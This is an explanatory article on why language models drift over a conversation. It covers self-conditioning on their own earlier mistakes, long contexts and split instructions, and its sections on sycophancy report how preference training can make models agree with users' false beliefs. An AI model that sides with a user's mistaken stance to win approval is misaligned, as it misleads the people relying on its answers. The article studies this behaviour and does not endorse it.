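# How language models drift by following their own earlier answers and mistakes

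## What conversational drift is and why a model's own words can cause it

A large language model is a program that continues a given text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT use a model of this kind to hold a conversation, in which the user and the model take turns writing. Conversational drift is a change in the model's accuracy, stance or behaviour over the turns of one conversation. For example, an assistant may solve a problem correctly at the start and get the same problem wrong an hour later, or slowly abandon a format that the user asked for in the first message.

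When a language model's answers get worse over a conversation, the cause may be its own earlier replies. Those replies, including any mistakes, are part of the text the model continues, and they affect what it writes next. This influence is called self-conditioning, and it can occur without any pressure from the user. User pressure is another possible cause, and it is natural to look for it first because language models often agree with people who are wrong.

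### How a chat works turn by turn

A language model carries nothing over from one reply to the next, even though a chat can feel like talking to something that remembers. In its guide for developers, OpenAI describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless". To keep a conversation going, the developer's software sends the whole exchange so far, including the model's latest reply and the user's new message, as fresh input. Developers can instead pass only an identifier for the previous response, but OpenAI still bills every earlier token in the chain as input.

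Suppose a user sends messages u₁, u₂ and u₃, and the model replies to them with y₁, y₂ and y₃. The reply y₁ depends only on u₁, y₂ depends on u₁, y₁ and u₂, and y₃ depends on all five earlier messages. Each reply therefore becomes part of the input for every later one. This input is called the context, or history, and the context window limits how many tokens a request can hold. Some models write out reasoning before they answer, and with certain OpenAI models the developer can include that reasoning in later requests. The visible answers are normally included either way, and nothing in the procedure marks an old answer as right or wrong.

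### Four causes of one wrong answer

In an invented example of the difficulty, a user says she is taking fifteen people to a museum where tickets cost £12 each, and asks for the total. The assistant answers £180. She says that's perfect, because it's what she has already told everyone. They then discuss trains, lunch and the weather for thirty turns. While discussing lunch, she mentions that three of the group are under five, and some turns later she says that the museum lets under-fives in free. At the end she asks for the ticket total again. The assistant repeats £180, but the correct total is £144, for twelve tickets at £12 each.

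Any of four causes could have produced that reply. The user had committed herself to £180 and sounded pleased with it, so the model may have given the figure she seemed to want (approval-driven drift). £180 was also the model's own earlier answer, and self-conditioning could have led the model to repeat it even if she had never remarked on it. Third, models can lose accuracy merely because the context is long (long-context degradation), and the line about the under-fives came much earlier in the conversation. Finally, the price, headcount and exemption came in separate messages, and a model that would have worked out £144 from a single message may fail to combine them.

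These causes reinforce each other. Receiving information in pieces makes a model more likely to answer too soon, and the model then conditions its later replies on that premature answer. Every reply also makes the context longer. The transcript alone can't show which cause led to the drift, so finding out requires experiments that change one factor and hold the rest fixed.

Measuring drift does not identify its cause either. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's probabilities for its next tokens, turn by turn, with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which was given the user's original goal. The gap between the two hovered around a level particular to each model, contrary to the common expectation that it grows without limit as memory fails and errors compound. Reminders of the goal lowered that level (for Llama 3.1 8B, from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 on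 the paper's divergence measure). However, both models received the same conversation history, so the comparison would miss any shift that the history caused equally in both. In one task, the user's later messages also deliberately contradicted the original instructions, for example by asking for a more conversational tone when those instructions required a formal one, so obeying the user could itself register as drift.

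### Sycophancy and how training can produce it

Approval-driven drift is sycophancy spread over time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as a model's habit of siding with the stance a user states or implies, even when that conflicts with the facts or good judgement. The stance can build up over several turns, and a leading question is enough to convey it.

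Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most common explanation for the tendency. People choose which of two replies they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to those choices, so that the difference between two replies' scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, this training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If raters tend to favour replies that side with the user, the reward model learns this bias and the optimisation amplifies it.

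Suppose, for illustration, that a model initially agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and every agreeing reply scores half a point more than every correction. At β = 1, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of about 1.65 and the rate rises to 41%. At β = 2, the rate reaches 54%. If the model almost never agreed at first, the rate would hardly rise, because there would be little agreement to amplify.

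Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor replies that agree with a user's mistaken belief. They added such beliefs to questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. When the researchers then picked the best-scoring reply from larger and larger batches, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on what the reward model has learned.

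The best-known product failure fits this account reasonably well. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

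Preference training is probably not the only cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons. The researchers acknowledge, however, that raters' tastes may have influenced the models through the fine-tuning data, because larger, preference-trained models wrote much of that data.

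*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) partly reconciles the two camps. Across five families of open models, the models already deferred to claims in the prompt before any fine-tuning. Dropping a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent at that point and appeared with later training, in one family most strongly at supervised fine-tuning. This second behaviour matters more for drift because it takes at least two turns. On this evidence, later training does produce it, but it seems wrong to blame the preference stage alone.

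### Agreement that is warranted

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) distinguish sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement by comparing the user's claim, the model's reply and the correct answer. If a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model repeats 5, the agreement is sycophantic, whereas repeating a user's correct claim of 6 is genuine agreement. In their main experiments, the researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so that they would not mistake a lack of knowledge for sycophancy.

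They then looked for the distinction in the models' internal activations. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations over examples that showed it and over examples that did not, and used the difference between the two averages as that behaviour's direction. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost the same in the early layers (a cosine similarity of about 0.99) but had little in common by layer 25 (about 0.07). Averaged across layers, adding the sycophantic direction to the activations changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points, and the rates of genuine agreement and flattery by about one point at most. The separation was weaker but still present on harder questions without the knowledge filter.

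So identical replies can have different internal causes. That is encouraging if we want to tell causes of drift apart, although Vennemeyer and colleagues studied a model's agreement with the user, not with itself. Their classification also fits the museum example poorly. The user gave a false figure of £180 and the model repeated it, though it can presumably do the sum when someone states it clearly. By their definition, the final reply is sycophantic agreement, but the user was only repeating a figure the model had supplied.

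### What "non-social" means

Drift is called non-social here when it occurs even though the user expresses no preference for any answer. A neutral user, real or simulated, only supplies information and asks questions. If the assistant still ends on £180 without the remark about having told everyone £180, the drift is non-social.

Shapira and colleagues count only agreement with a false stance as sycophancy. They exclude what they call competency failures, which occur without any stance to agree with. Self-conditioning also falls outside their definition, but it isn't quite incompetence, because the model may answer a question correctly in a fresh conversation and get it wrong only when its own earlier answers are in the context.

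Social and non-social influence are harder to separate than the definition suggests. Yao and colleagues included a control sentence that mentions an option without endorsing it ("One of the listed options is B"). It shifted the models' answers towards that option at least half as far as a professor's statement that the option was correct, and sometimes just as far. Much of what looks like deference to a speaker may therefore be an effect of which words appear in the context. Conversely, a model could stick to its first answer for social reasons even when the user is neutral, if raters during training liked replies that stayed consistent with earlier ones.

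Self-conditioning takes two forms. In one, the model holds on to an early assumption. The assistant assumed that all fifteen visitors would pay, and kept assuming it after being told that three would not. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that models relied too much on early assumptions in this way when users revealed a task bit by bit. This form is recognizable because the late error has the same content as the early one.

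In the other form, the model makes new errors more often once earlier ones are in its context. After getting the tickets wrong, the assistant would also get the train fares and the lunch bill wrong, though neither depends on the ticket price. Experiments test for this form by having a model keep a running sum and measuring how often it makes a mistake. A model could show either form without the other, and a fix for one might not fix the other.

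### Why the cause matters

Each of the four causes needs a different remedy. Training is the natural place to address approval-driven drift, and Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false stance. For self-conditioning, the user or developer can remove the faulty replies from the history or start a new conversation. Long-context degradation needs a shorter context, which may mean cutting even turns that contain no errors. When the cause is information given piecemeal, restating every fact in one message may be enough.

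A remedy aimed at the wrong cause can be useless or even harmful. The agreement penalty applies only to prompts that carry a false stance, so it doesn't penalise a model for repeating its own mistake to a neutral user. A developer who wrongly blames drift on sycophancy might also train the model to hold its ground. Yao and colleagues point out that a model that holds its answers more firmly resists correction when it is wrong as much as when it is right. If the museum visitor then objected that three of her party get in free, that model would be more likely to keep its answer of £180.

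## Past errors in the context raise the rate of new errors

A task with no user to please helps test whether a model's old mistakes cause new ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used such a task, in which language models keep a running sum. The model first receives a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each later message contains one or more of those words. The model must look up their values, add them to the total so far, and reply with only the new total. In one sample conversation, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, so the first total is 57. The next two words, "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), bring it down to −39.

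The user here is neutral and never says whether an earlier total was right. The model also doesn't have to plan or recall facts from training, because the words specify the steps and the dictionary provides the values.

When Sinha and colleagues tested the individual steps separately, models looked up values and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly over many turns. The models slowly got worse when they had to add each new number to their own previous total, and did even worse when they also had to do the lookup. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is keeping the total up to date.

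The first runs used seven open models, four from the Qwen3 family (4 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) and three from Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion). Each turn supplied one word, and the models answered without writing out their reasoning. All except the two smallest got the first total right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

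### Telling a rising error rate from a steady one

That last figure doesn't show that the error rate rose. If a model gets each turn right with a fixed probability p, it completes t turns without a mistake with probability p^t, which shrinks towards zero unless the model is perfect. At a steady accuracy of 95.5% per turn, half of the runs would contain a mistake by turn 15. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) also points out that the share of runs without a mistake can fall whether the error rate is constant or rising.

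Even at a constant error rate, the chance of at least one mistake can grow quickly over repeated rounds. In the guessing game in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), Claude Opus 5 gave a wrong answer in 3.3–20.8% of the judged rounds, but gave at least one wrong answer in five of the eight games played with 16 abstracts. Eight games is a very small sample, and these results could occur without later rounds being worse than early ones.

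An inherited error can also be mistaken for a new one. Suppose the model in the sample conversation had answered 67 instead of 57, and then −29 instead of −39. Both totals are wrong, but the second update is right, because it subtracts 96 from the previous total. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis sessions, has a separate category for cases in which the current step is sound but relies on an earlier wrong result. These were the largest group of errors specific to long sessions. They matter to anyone who needs the answer, but they aren't evidence that the model has become more error-prone.

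Sinha and colleagues therefore measure turn accuracy, the share of runs in which the change from the previous total to the new one is correct, whatever the previous total was. The −29 counts as correct. A model with a steady error rate would have a flat turn accuracy, but the measured accuracy fell as the turns went on. (Read strictly, the measure also penalises a model that notices its slip and goes straight from 67 to the true total of −39. That probably matters little for models that answer directly, since they would have to re-add everything without writing anything down.)

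### Replacing the model's earlier answers

Turn accuracy could fall because the context grows longer or because it fills up with the model's own errors, and in an ordinary run both happen at once. Comparing runs with many early errors to runs with few wouldn't show which is responsible, because some dictionaries may be harder and cause errors both early and late.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of context length from the effect of past errors by rewriting the history. They replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what fraction of those were wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier total is correct, which they call a healed history, any drop in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 100 comes from the length of the context. Any further drop at turn 100 as the share of wrong totals rises comes from the errors, because the number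 of turns hasn't changed.

Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further each time the researchers raised the share of injected errors. Larger models lost much less accuracy as the history grew longer. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history. But their accuracy also fell steadily as the share of errors rose, perhaps because a model trained to produce likely continuations will follow a history full of mistakes with another mistake.

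So increasing model size largely solved the length problem, at least up to 100 turns, but did not remove self-conditioning. The researchers also claim in one figure caption that size increases self-conditioning. It seems safer to say only that size doesn't remove it, because a model that is nearly perfect on a clean history also has more accuracy to lose. The injected histories were also artificial, because a good model would be unlikely to produce a long run of wrong totals by itself. They show that errors in the context can cause more errors, but not how much accuracy a model loses this way in ordinary use.

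### How the errors add up over 100 turns

In a hypothetical example, a model has a 1% chance of error on each turn until its first error, and a 5% chance on every turn after that. A second model, for comparison, has a 1% chance on every turn.

| Over 100 turns | Steady 1% | 1%, then 5% after any error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a run with no errors | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Expected number of errors | 1.0 | about 2.5 |
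| Accuracy at turn 100 | 99% | about 96.5% |

The chance that the history contains no errors when turn t begins is 0.99^(t−1). The second model's chance of error on that turn is therefore 0.01 × 0.99^(t−1) + 0.05 × (1 − 0.99^(t−1)), which simplifies to 0.05 − 0.04 × 0.99^(t−1). This is about 3.5% at turn 100. The expected number of errors over all 100 turns is about 2.5.

The first row is the same for both models because an error-free run never contains the error that would raise the rate to 5%. Each of its 100 turns has the original 1% risk of error, so the probability of such a run is 0.99^100. Self-conditioning can affect only runs that already contain an error, so a benchmark that counts only perfect runs would not detect it. Neither would "horizon length", which Sinha and colleagues define as the first step at which the share of perfect runs drops below a chosen level. At a level of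 50%, both models have a horizon of 69 turns.

In the example, self-conditioning alone leaves the error rate at 1% among runs that are still free of errors, even at turn 100. If the rate rises in such runs, something else must be contributing. Serval measured a similar rate for Qwen3-8B, without thinking, on a 400-step ledger where one of the model's jobs was to recognise records it had already seen. Among runs with no earlier mistake at that job, the error rate rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, so earlier recognition errors can't explain the rise. The late mistakes were a mix of failures to recognise records from long before and new records wrongly identified as already seen.

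In a follow-up by Serval, the model also had to number each record, which it had done without a mistake in 8,000 steps. When Serval changed one of the model's past answers so that the count was 10 too high, the model continued from the false number, and its later counts were still 10 too high in all 20 runs. Those later additions of 1 would be correct under turn accuracy, so the result shows that the model depends on its own past answers, but not that its error rate rises. A reminder of the true count before each message fixed the numbering within two steps.

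How far the error rate rises depends largely on whether errors after the first do further damage. In the invented example, only the first error raises the rate. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes an alternative in which every earlier error adds the same amount c to the chance of failure. The error rate at step t is then roughly q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the rate with a clean history. If q is 1% and c is 0.04, the rate reaches about 49% by turn 100, compared with 3.5% in the invented example. The formula is only a rough guide because the paper does not fit it to data and it breaks down as the predicted rate nears 100%. The running-sum experiment suggests that more errors do more harm, but not that each one does the same harm.

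### Thinking, self-checks and a shorter memory

The results so far come from models that answered immediately. Sinha and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models in thinking mode, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. They removed this reasoning from the history after each turn, leaving only the answer. Self-conditioning disappeared, and accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the injected error rate, even when every earlier total was wrong.

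They offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train these models to think, may have made the models aim for a correct result instead of a plausible continuation. Or the model may approach each turn afresh because its earlier reasoning is no longer in the context. The researchers read through the reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers, which supports the second explanation.

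That observation is a little puzzling, because a running sum depends on the previous total. Either the models re-added all the values from the start, or they used the last total without mentioning it. If they re-added everything, the old totals could not have influenced the answer, and we could learn little from the result about tasks where a model must build on its earlier work.

Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have the same effect, and accuracy still dropped as the rate of injected errors rose. Gemma3 models stopped reasoning after a few turns unless their earlier reasoning stayed in the history, so the researchers left it in and generated flawed reasoning to go with the flawed totals. They consider this a less controlled test, partly because an error can enter at either the lookup or the addition.

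Prompting models to recheck the previous total each turn, and to recalculate the whole sum if necessary, had mixed results. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checking used up their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The thinking models barely improved. They tended to overthink and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

A simpler remedy, keeping only the most recent turns in the context, worked better. The fewer turns the researchers kept, the longer Gemma3 12B stayed accurate. This method suits a running sum unusually well because the model needs only the dictionary, the last total and the new word. A user planning a trip can't discard everything before the last few messages. Dropping old turns also shortens the context and removes errors at the same time, so the improvement alone doesn't show whether length or errors caused the loss of accuracy.

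Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could process in one reply while getting the sum right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could process no more than six. With thinking, Claude 4 Sonnet processed 432 and GPT-5 processed 2,176. These results are not evidence about self-conditioning between turns, because a single reply has no earlier replies in its context.

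### Estimates from failed agents

Agents are models that act through software over many steps, and their histories contain failed searches and bad plans as well as wrong answers. To look for self-conditioning in agents, Sinha and colleagues searched failed runs, already annotated by another team, for cases in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes until the run broke down. They estimated that failures resembling self-conditioning made up roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general-purpose assistants), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home) and 33% on WebShop (shopping in a simulated store).

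These percentages are much weaker evidence than the running sum. They are shares of failures, not of all runs, and they depend on interpreting each transcript to explain the failure. The researchers' categories include inefficient plans and misjudged progress. An agent that repeatedly searches for the same product may be copying its earlier searches, or it may be unable to come up with another approach, in which case a clean history wouldn't help. Nobody tested this by replacing the errors in the history. The researchers also warn that judging which steps were correct is subjective in tasks like these.

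### Wrong drafts and contextual drag

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) challenged the encouraging results for thinking models within months. It tested 11 reasoning models and found that failed attempts in the context still led them to make errors. Each model first attempted problems with nothing else in the prompt. It then attempted them with one or two wrong solutions included, and was told to check each draft step by step, judge whether it was correct, and write a correct solution if it wasn't.

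The eight tasks covered competition mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, code reasoning and a number puzzle. The researchers took drafts from the three open models that did best on each task, to avoid obviously poor ones. They also kept only problems that these models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models on two tasks, the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and the Game of 24 puzzle.

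| Model | AIME 2024: no draft / one wrong / two wrong | Game of 24: no draft / one wrong / two wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 / 17.5 / 21.3 | 78.3 / 41.6 / 39.3 |
| Qwen3-32B (thinking) | 65.0 / 41.3 / 30.0 | 78.5 / 43.4 / 25.5 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 / 67.5 / 63.1 | 79.5 / 56.7 / 51.5 |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 / 88.1 / 86.3 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 / 98.8 / 95.0 | not tested |

Cheng and colleagues summarise the losses as 10–20%, which describes most open models on the mathematics problems. On the Game of 24, the open models lost 20 to 43 percentage points after one wrong draft. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers tested only on mathematics because of the cost, never lost more than about 6 points. Each mathematics set had just 10 to 21 problems, so small differences there mean little. The paper's table also has identical results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro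 on one set, which may be a copying error. The selection of problems probably makes the losses larger than they would be on the full benchmarks.

The drafts affected how the models approached a problem as well as how often they solved it. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers into an expression worth 24. Any such expression can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations where branches meet. Two trees are close if it takes few insertions, deletions or relabellings to turn one into the other. With the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, for example, (7 − 8 ÷ 4) × 8 is wrong because it equals 40, while (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4 is right. Swapping the 4 and the final 8 turns the first expression into the second, so their trees are only two relabellings apart.

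The models wrote solutions closer to a wrong draft when the draft was in the prompt than when it was not. This remained true after the researchers deleted a line that allowed the model to reuse sound ideas from the draft. A small distance doesn't prove that an answer is bad, as the example shows, but here it indicates that the models were following the draft's approach. Another paper, *Pigeonholing* (2026), found that over 75% of the wrong choices on multiple-choice questions repeated a mistake already in the context.

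### Knowing that the draft is wrong

To test whether the models had simply failed to notice the mistakes, Cheng and colleagues stated repeatedly in the prompt that the draft was incorrect and that the model must not copy its answer. On the AIME 2024 problems, this reduced Qwen3-32B's loss from about 24 points to 16, but GPT-OSS-120B's loss grew from about 23 points to 41. The one clear exception to these losses was a general-knowledge test, on which five of the six models did better with the labelled draft than with none, perhaps because the test is multiple-choice and knowing that one option is wrong makes the question easier.

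The researchers also looked separately at replies in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In these replies, Nemotron-32B scored 93.3% on AIME 2024, up from 83.8% without a draft, while GPT-OSS-20B scored 28.5%, down from 51.9%. This comparison favours the models because it leaves out every reply in which they missed the error. So recognising a mistake can be enough to keep some models from being misled by it, but not others.

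*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a related problem in agents built on small language models. After an action failed, it was often the agent's most likely next move, although it had never been the most likely move before. A report of failure contains the text of the failed action, and any text in the context may become more likely to reappear. This may also make the correct action more likely, since it often differs from the failed one in a single detail, but the failed action's probability rose relative to that of the correct one.

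Cheng and colleagues tried to fix contextual drag in two ways. They had the model filter or rewrite the drafts before using them, which recovered much of the lost accuracy in many cases but not all. They also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start from scratch whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. Its score on AIME 2024 with one wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still short of 51.9%, and the trained model made less use of correct drafts.

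### Why the two studies disagree about thinking

Sinha and colleagues seem to have found that thinking removes the influence of past errors, while Cheng and colleagues seem to have found that it doesn't. Neither the choice of models nor the removal of old reasoning can fully explain the difference, because both teams tested Qwen3 models in thinking mode and deleted the hidden thinking before showing earlier answers to the model.

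However, the errors were very different. In the running sum, an error is a wrong number from an earlier turn. It contains no reasoning for the model to follow, and the new turn is about a new word. In *Contextual Drag*, the error is a full written solution to the same problem the model has to solve. Even without the hidden thinking, that solution contains reasoning the model can follow. The Gemma3 result fits this account, because self-conditioning persisted when flawed reasoning stayed in the history. But those models also lacked the special training, so the result doesn't isolate the cause.

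Instructions may matter as well. The prompts in *Contextual Drag* told the model to work through the draft, whereas the thinking models in the running-sum test ignored their earlier answers. But checking can't be the only cause, since models that weren't told to check the draft still did worse than with no draft. The problems in *Contextual Drag* were also much harder than the running sums. A thinking model almost never makes a mistake when adding one number, so any distraction would be hard to detect in its score.

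*Contextual Drag* may also not measure self-conditioning, because the drafts were in the prompt rather than in the model's earlier turns, and many of them came from other models. In one experiment that comes closer to self-conditioning, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own previous solution. Its accuracy fell from round to round, while the accuracy of a majority vote over independent attempts kept rising. A model's own work can evidently mislead it, but the experiment tested only this model, which was among those most affected by wrong drafts.

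Thinking may even let the problem occur within a single reply, because the model reads its own long reasoning as it continues. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) examines reasoning models that get stuck repeating themselves and identifies self-conditioning as a factor that can worsen the loops, although they can also arise without it. Deleting the reasoning after each turn protects the next reply from it, but not the current one.

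Thinking seems to protect some models from wrong past answers when the next step is easy and they don't need to revisit those answers, but it seems to help much less when they have to work from a flawed attempt at the same problem. A direct test would vary these conditions one at a time, for instance by placing wrong worked solutions to earlier, unrelated problems in a thinking model's own turns.

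### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the running-sum experiment on models released since mid-2026. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had small losses, so the strongest current models are plausibly less affected by earlier errors. But both models are now old, and neither was included in the test with rewritten turns.

The nearest recent evidence comes from a study of agents, *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers froze tasks such as filling in a weekly plan after an agent had entered a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over with the history either unchanged or edited. When they rewrote the history to show the correct value but left the wrong one in the plan, the share of the next few entries that were correct fell from 50% to 44%. When they kept the error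 and added a note that identified it and gave the correct value, the share rose to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length.

A healed history made things worse here, whereas it helped in the running sum. The two results are compatible because turn accuracy never requires a model to repair an old total, while in 272 of the 319 frozen tasks the wrong entry counted towards the score. A model that reads a clean history has no reason to go back and fix that entry. The experiment also doesn't measure self-conditioning in the strict sense, because the new model was continuing another model's work.

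The truthful note succeeded where the warnings in *Contextual Drag* often failed, possibly because it supplied the right value as well as reporting an error. In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues varied whether an agent's history reported that a database change had succeeded or failed, and whether the change had really happened. Across eight models, including Grok 4.6, a report of success was generally more helpful, or less harmful, when the change had really happened. Removing errors from an agent's history is therefore safe only if someone has also undone their effects.

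## Early assumptions that the model fails to give up

The running-sum test measures how often a model makes new errors, but self-conditioning can also make a model persist in an old one. Researchers first described a version of this within single replies, in models that are now long out of date.

### Defending a wrong first answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out. They wrote 500 questions of each of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before doing any working. The answer was often wrong, and a false explanation followed. GPT-4,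 for example, denied that 9,677 is prime and claimed that 13 × 745 = 9,677. (The product is 9,685.)

The researchers then asked the same model about each false claim in a new session, for example whether 13 is a factor of 9,677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%, so the models could usually tell that a claim was false when it stood alone. Zhang and colleagues think the models made these claims to stay consistent with their earlier answers. Once "No" is in the context, a coherent continuation has to give a reason for it.

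The prime number questions are the weakest part of this evidence. Every number in that set was prime and every factor the models were asked to check was false, so a model that tended to answer "No" would get the first question wrong and then seem to recognise its mistake. The senator and flight questions avoid this problem because the wrong first answer was "Yes" and the right later answer was "No".

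Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed all the errors about senators and most of the others. But in about 95% of the replies that were still wrong, an early mistake in the reasoning also led to further false claims. Current thinking models don't have to commit to an answer in their first word. In a conversation, however, a model has to reply to each message before seeing the next, so it may commit to an answer before the user has finished explaining.

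### One instruction split over several turns

Laban and colleagues designed their experiment to measure how much such early commitments hurt performance. They took instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. The first piece states the general goal, every other piece adds one detail, and together the pieces hold all the information in the original. GPT-4o proposed the splits, and the researchers checked and edited them.

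In most of the tasks, a second model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing the one that best fit the conversation and rewording it to sound natural. The simulated user was neutral, and the model under test was not told that more details were coming. A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, so a model that started answering early and kept trying had several chances to be right.

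The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising documents with citations. Fifteen models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted about 600 instructions, ten times under each condition. On average they lost 39% of the score they had achieved when the whole instruction came in one message. The rewording explains little of this. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a bulleted list, the models kept 95.1% of their original score. GPT-4.1's results are fairly typical:

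| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Multiple turns alone don't cause the loss. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document just as well when it arrived two sentences at a time, presumably because each new pair of sentences leaves the earlier translation intact. A new condition in a maths problem, by contrast, can change the whole solution. When parts of an instruction did depend on each other, splitting it in two was enough to make both models unreliable. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the other models.

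Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's 90th-percentile score on each instruction fell by only 16% on average when the instruction was split, but the gap between that score and its 10th-percentile score more than doubled, to about 50 points. The same model, given the same facts, could succeed or fail depending on how the conversation went. The gap was still around 30 points with randomness at its lowest setting for both the model and the simulated user. Tiny differences remain even at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

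### A problem worked through

In one of the maths problems, Jay needs 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, or 8 an hour. His stock therefore grows by 12 an hour and reaches 60 after 5 hours.

In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The replies here are invented to show how an early answer can do harm. A cautious reply would be to ask how many snowballs he needs, but a hasty model might assume 50 snowballs at 25 an hour and answer two hours. The user next mentions that the fight is with his sister, which doesn't affect the answer. When the user says that Jay makes 20 an hour, the model replaces its invented rate and answers two and a half hours. When the user adds that he needs 60, the model replaces its invented target and answers three hours, which is correct given the facts so far.

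According to the last message, 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes. A model that starts afresh gets 5 hours. A model that starts from its previous answer of 3 hours may calculate that 24 snowballs melt in that time and that Jay needs another 72 minutes to replace them, for a total of 4 hours and 12 minutes. It uses every fact and does each sum correctly, but it leaves out the snowballs that melt during the extra 72 minutes. The mistake comes from adjusting a solution to a problem in which nothing melted.

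Here the user happened to replace both invented numbers, but an early answer often contains invented details that no later message mentions. The user in these experiments never comments on the model's guesses, so the model gets no instruction to drop them, and they stay in the context with the real facts. In one conversation that Laban and colleagues reproduce, Llama 3.1 8B invented four pastries in its first reply to a question about calories. It interpreted the later facts correctly but also kept adjusting the pastries it had invented, and its final answer gave the calories for one kind of muffin instead of the total of 85,000.

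Leftover guesses also make answers longer. In three of the four tasks measured for length, answers grew with each new attempt. Even entirely correct programs were 27% longer when written over several turns than when written from a single message.

In the Python and maths tasks, models did better when they gave their first full answer late in the conversation. Conversations where that answer came in the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. All 15 models scored higher in the latest group than in the earliest. The other four tasks couldn't be analysed this way because models nearly always answered at once. Early guessing may not explain the whole difference, because nobody assigned the models to answer early or late. Some problems may both lead models to guess quickly and be harder to solve, which would produce part of the difference.

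The model may also miss some facts because of where they appear in the conversation. In the summary task, where each turn added new documents, 20% of the citations after eight turns were to documents from the latest turn, compared with 8% to documents from the second or third. This neglect of the middle turns is closer to long-context degradation than to failing to give up an early assumption.

### Misread intentions as a rival explanation

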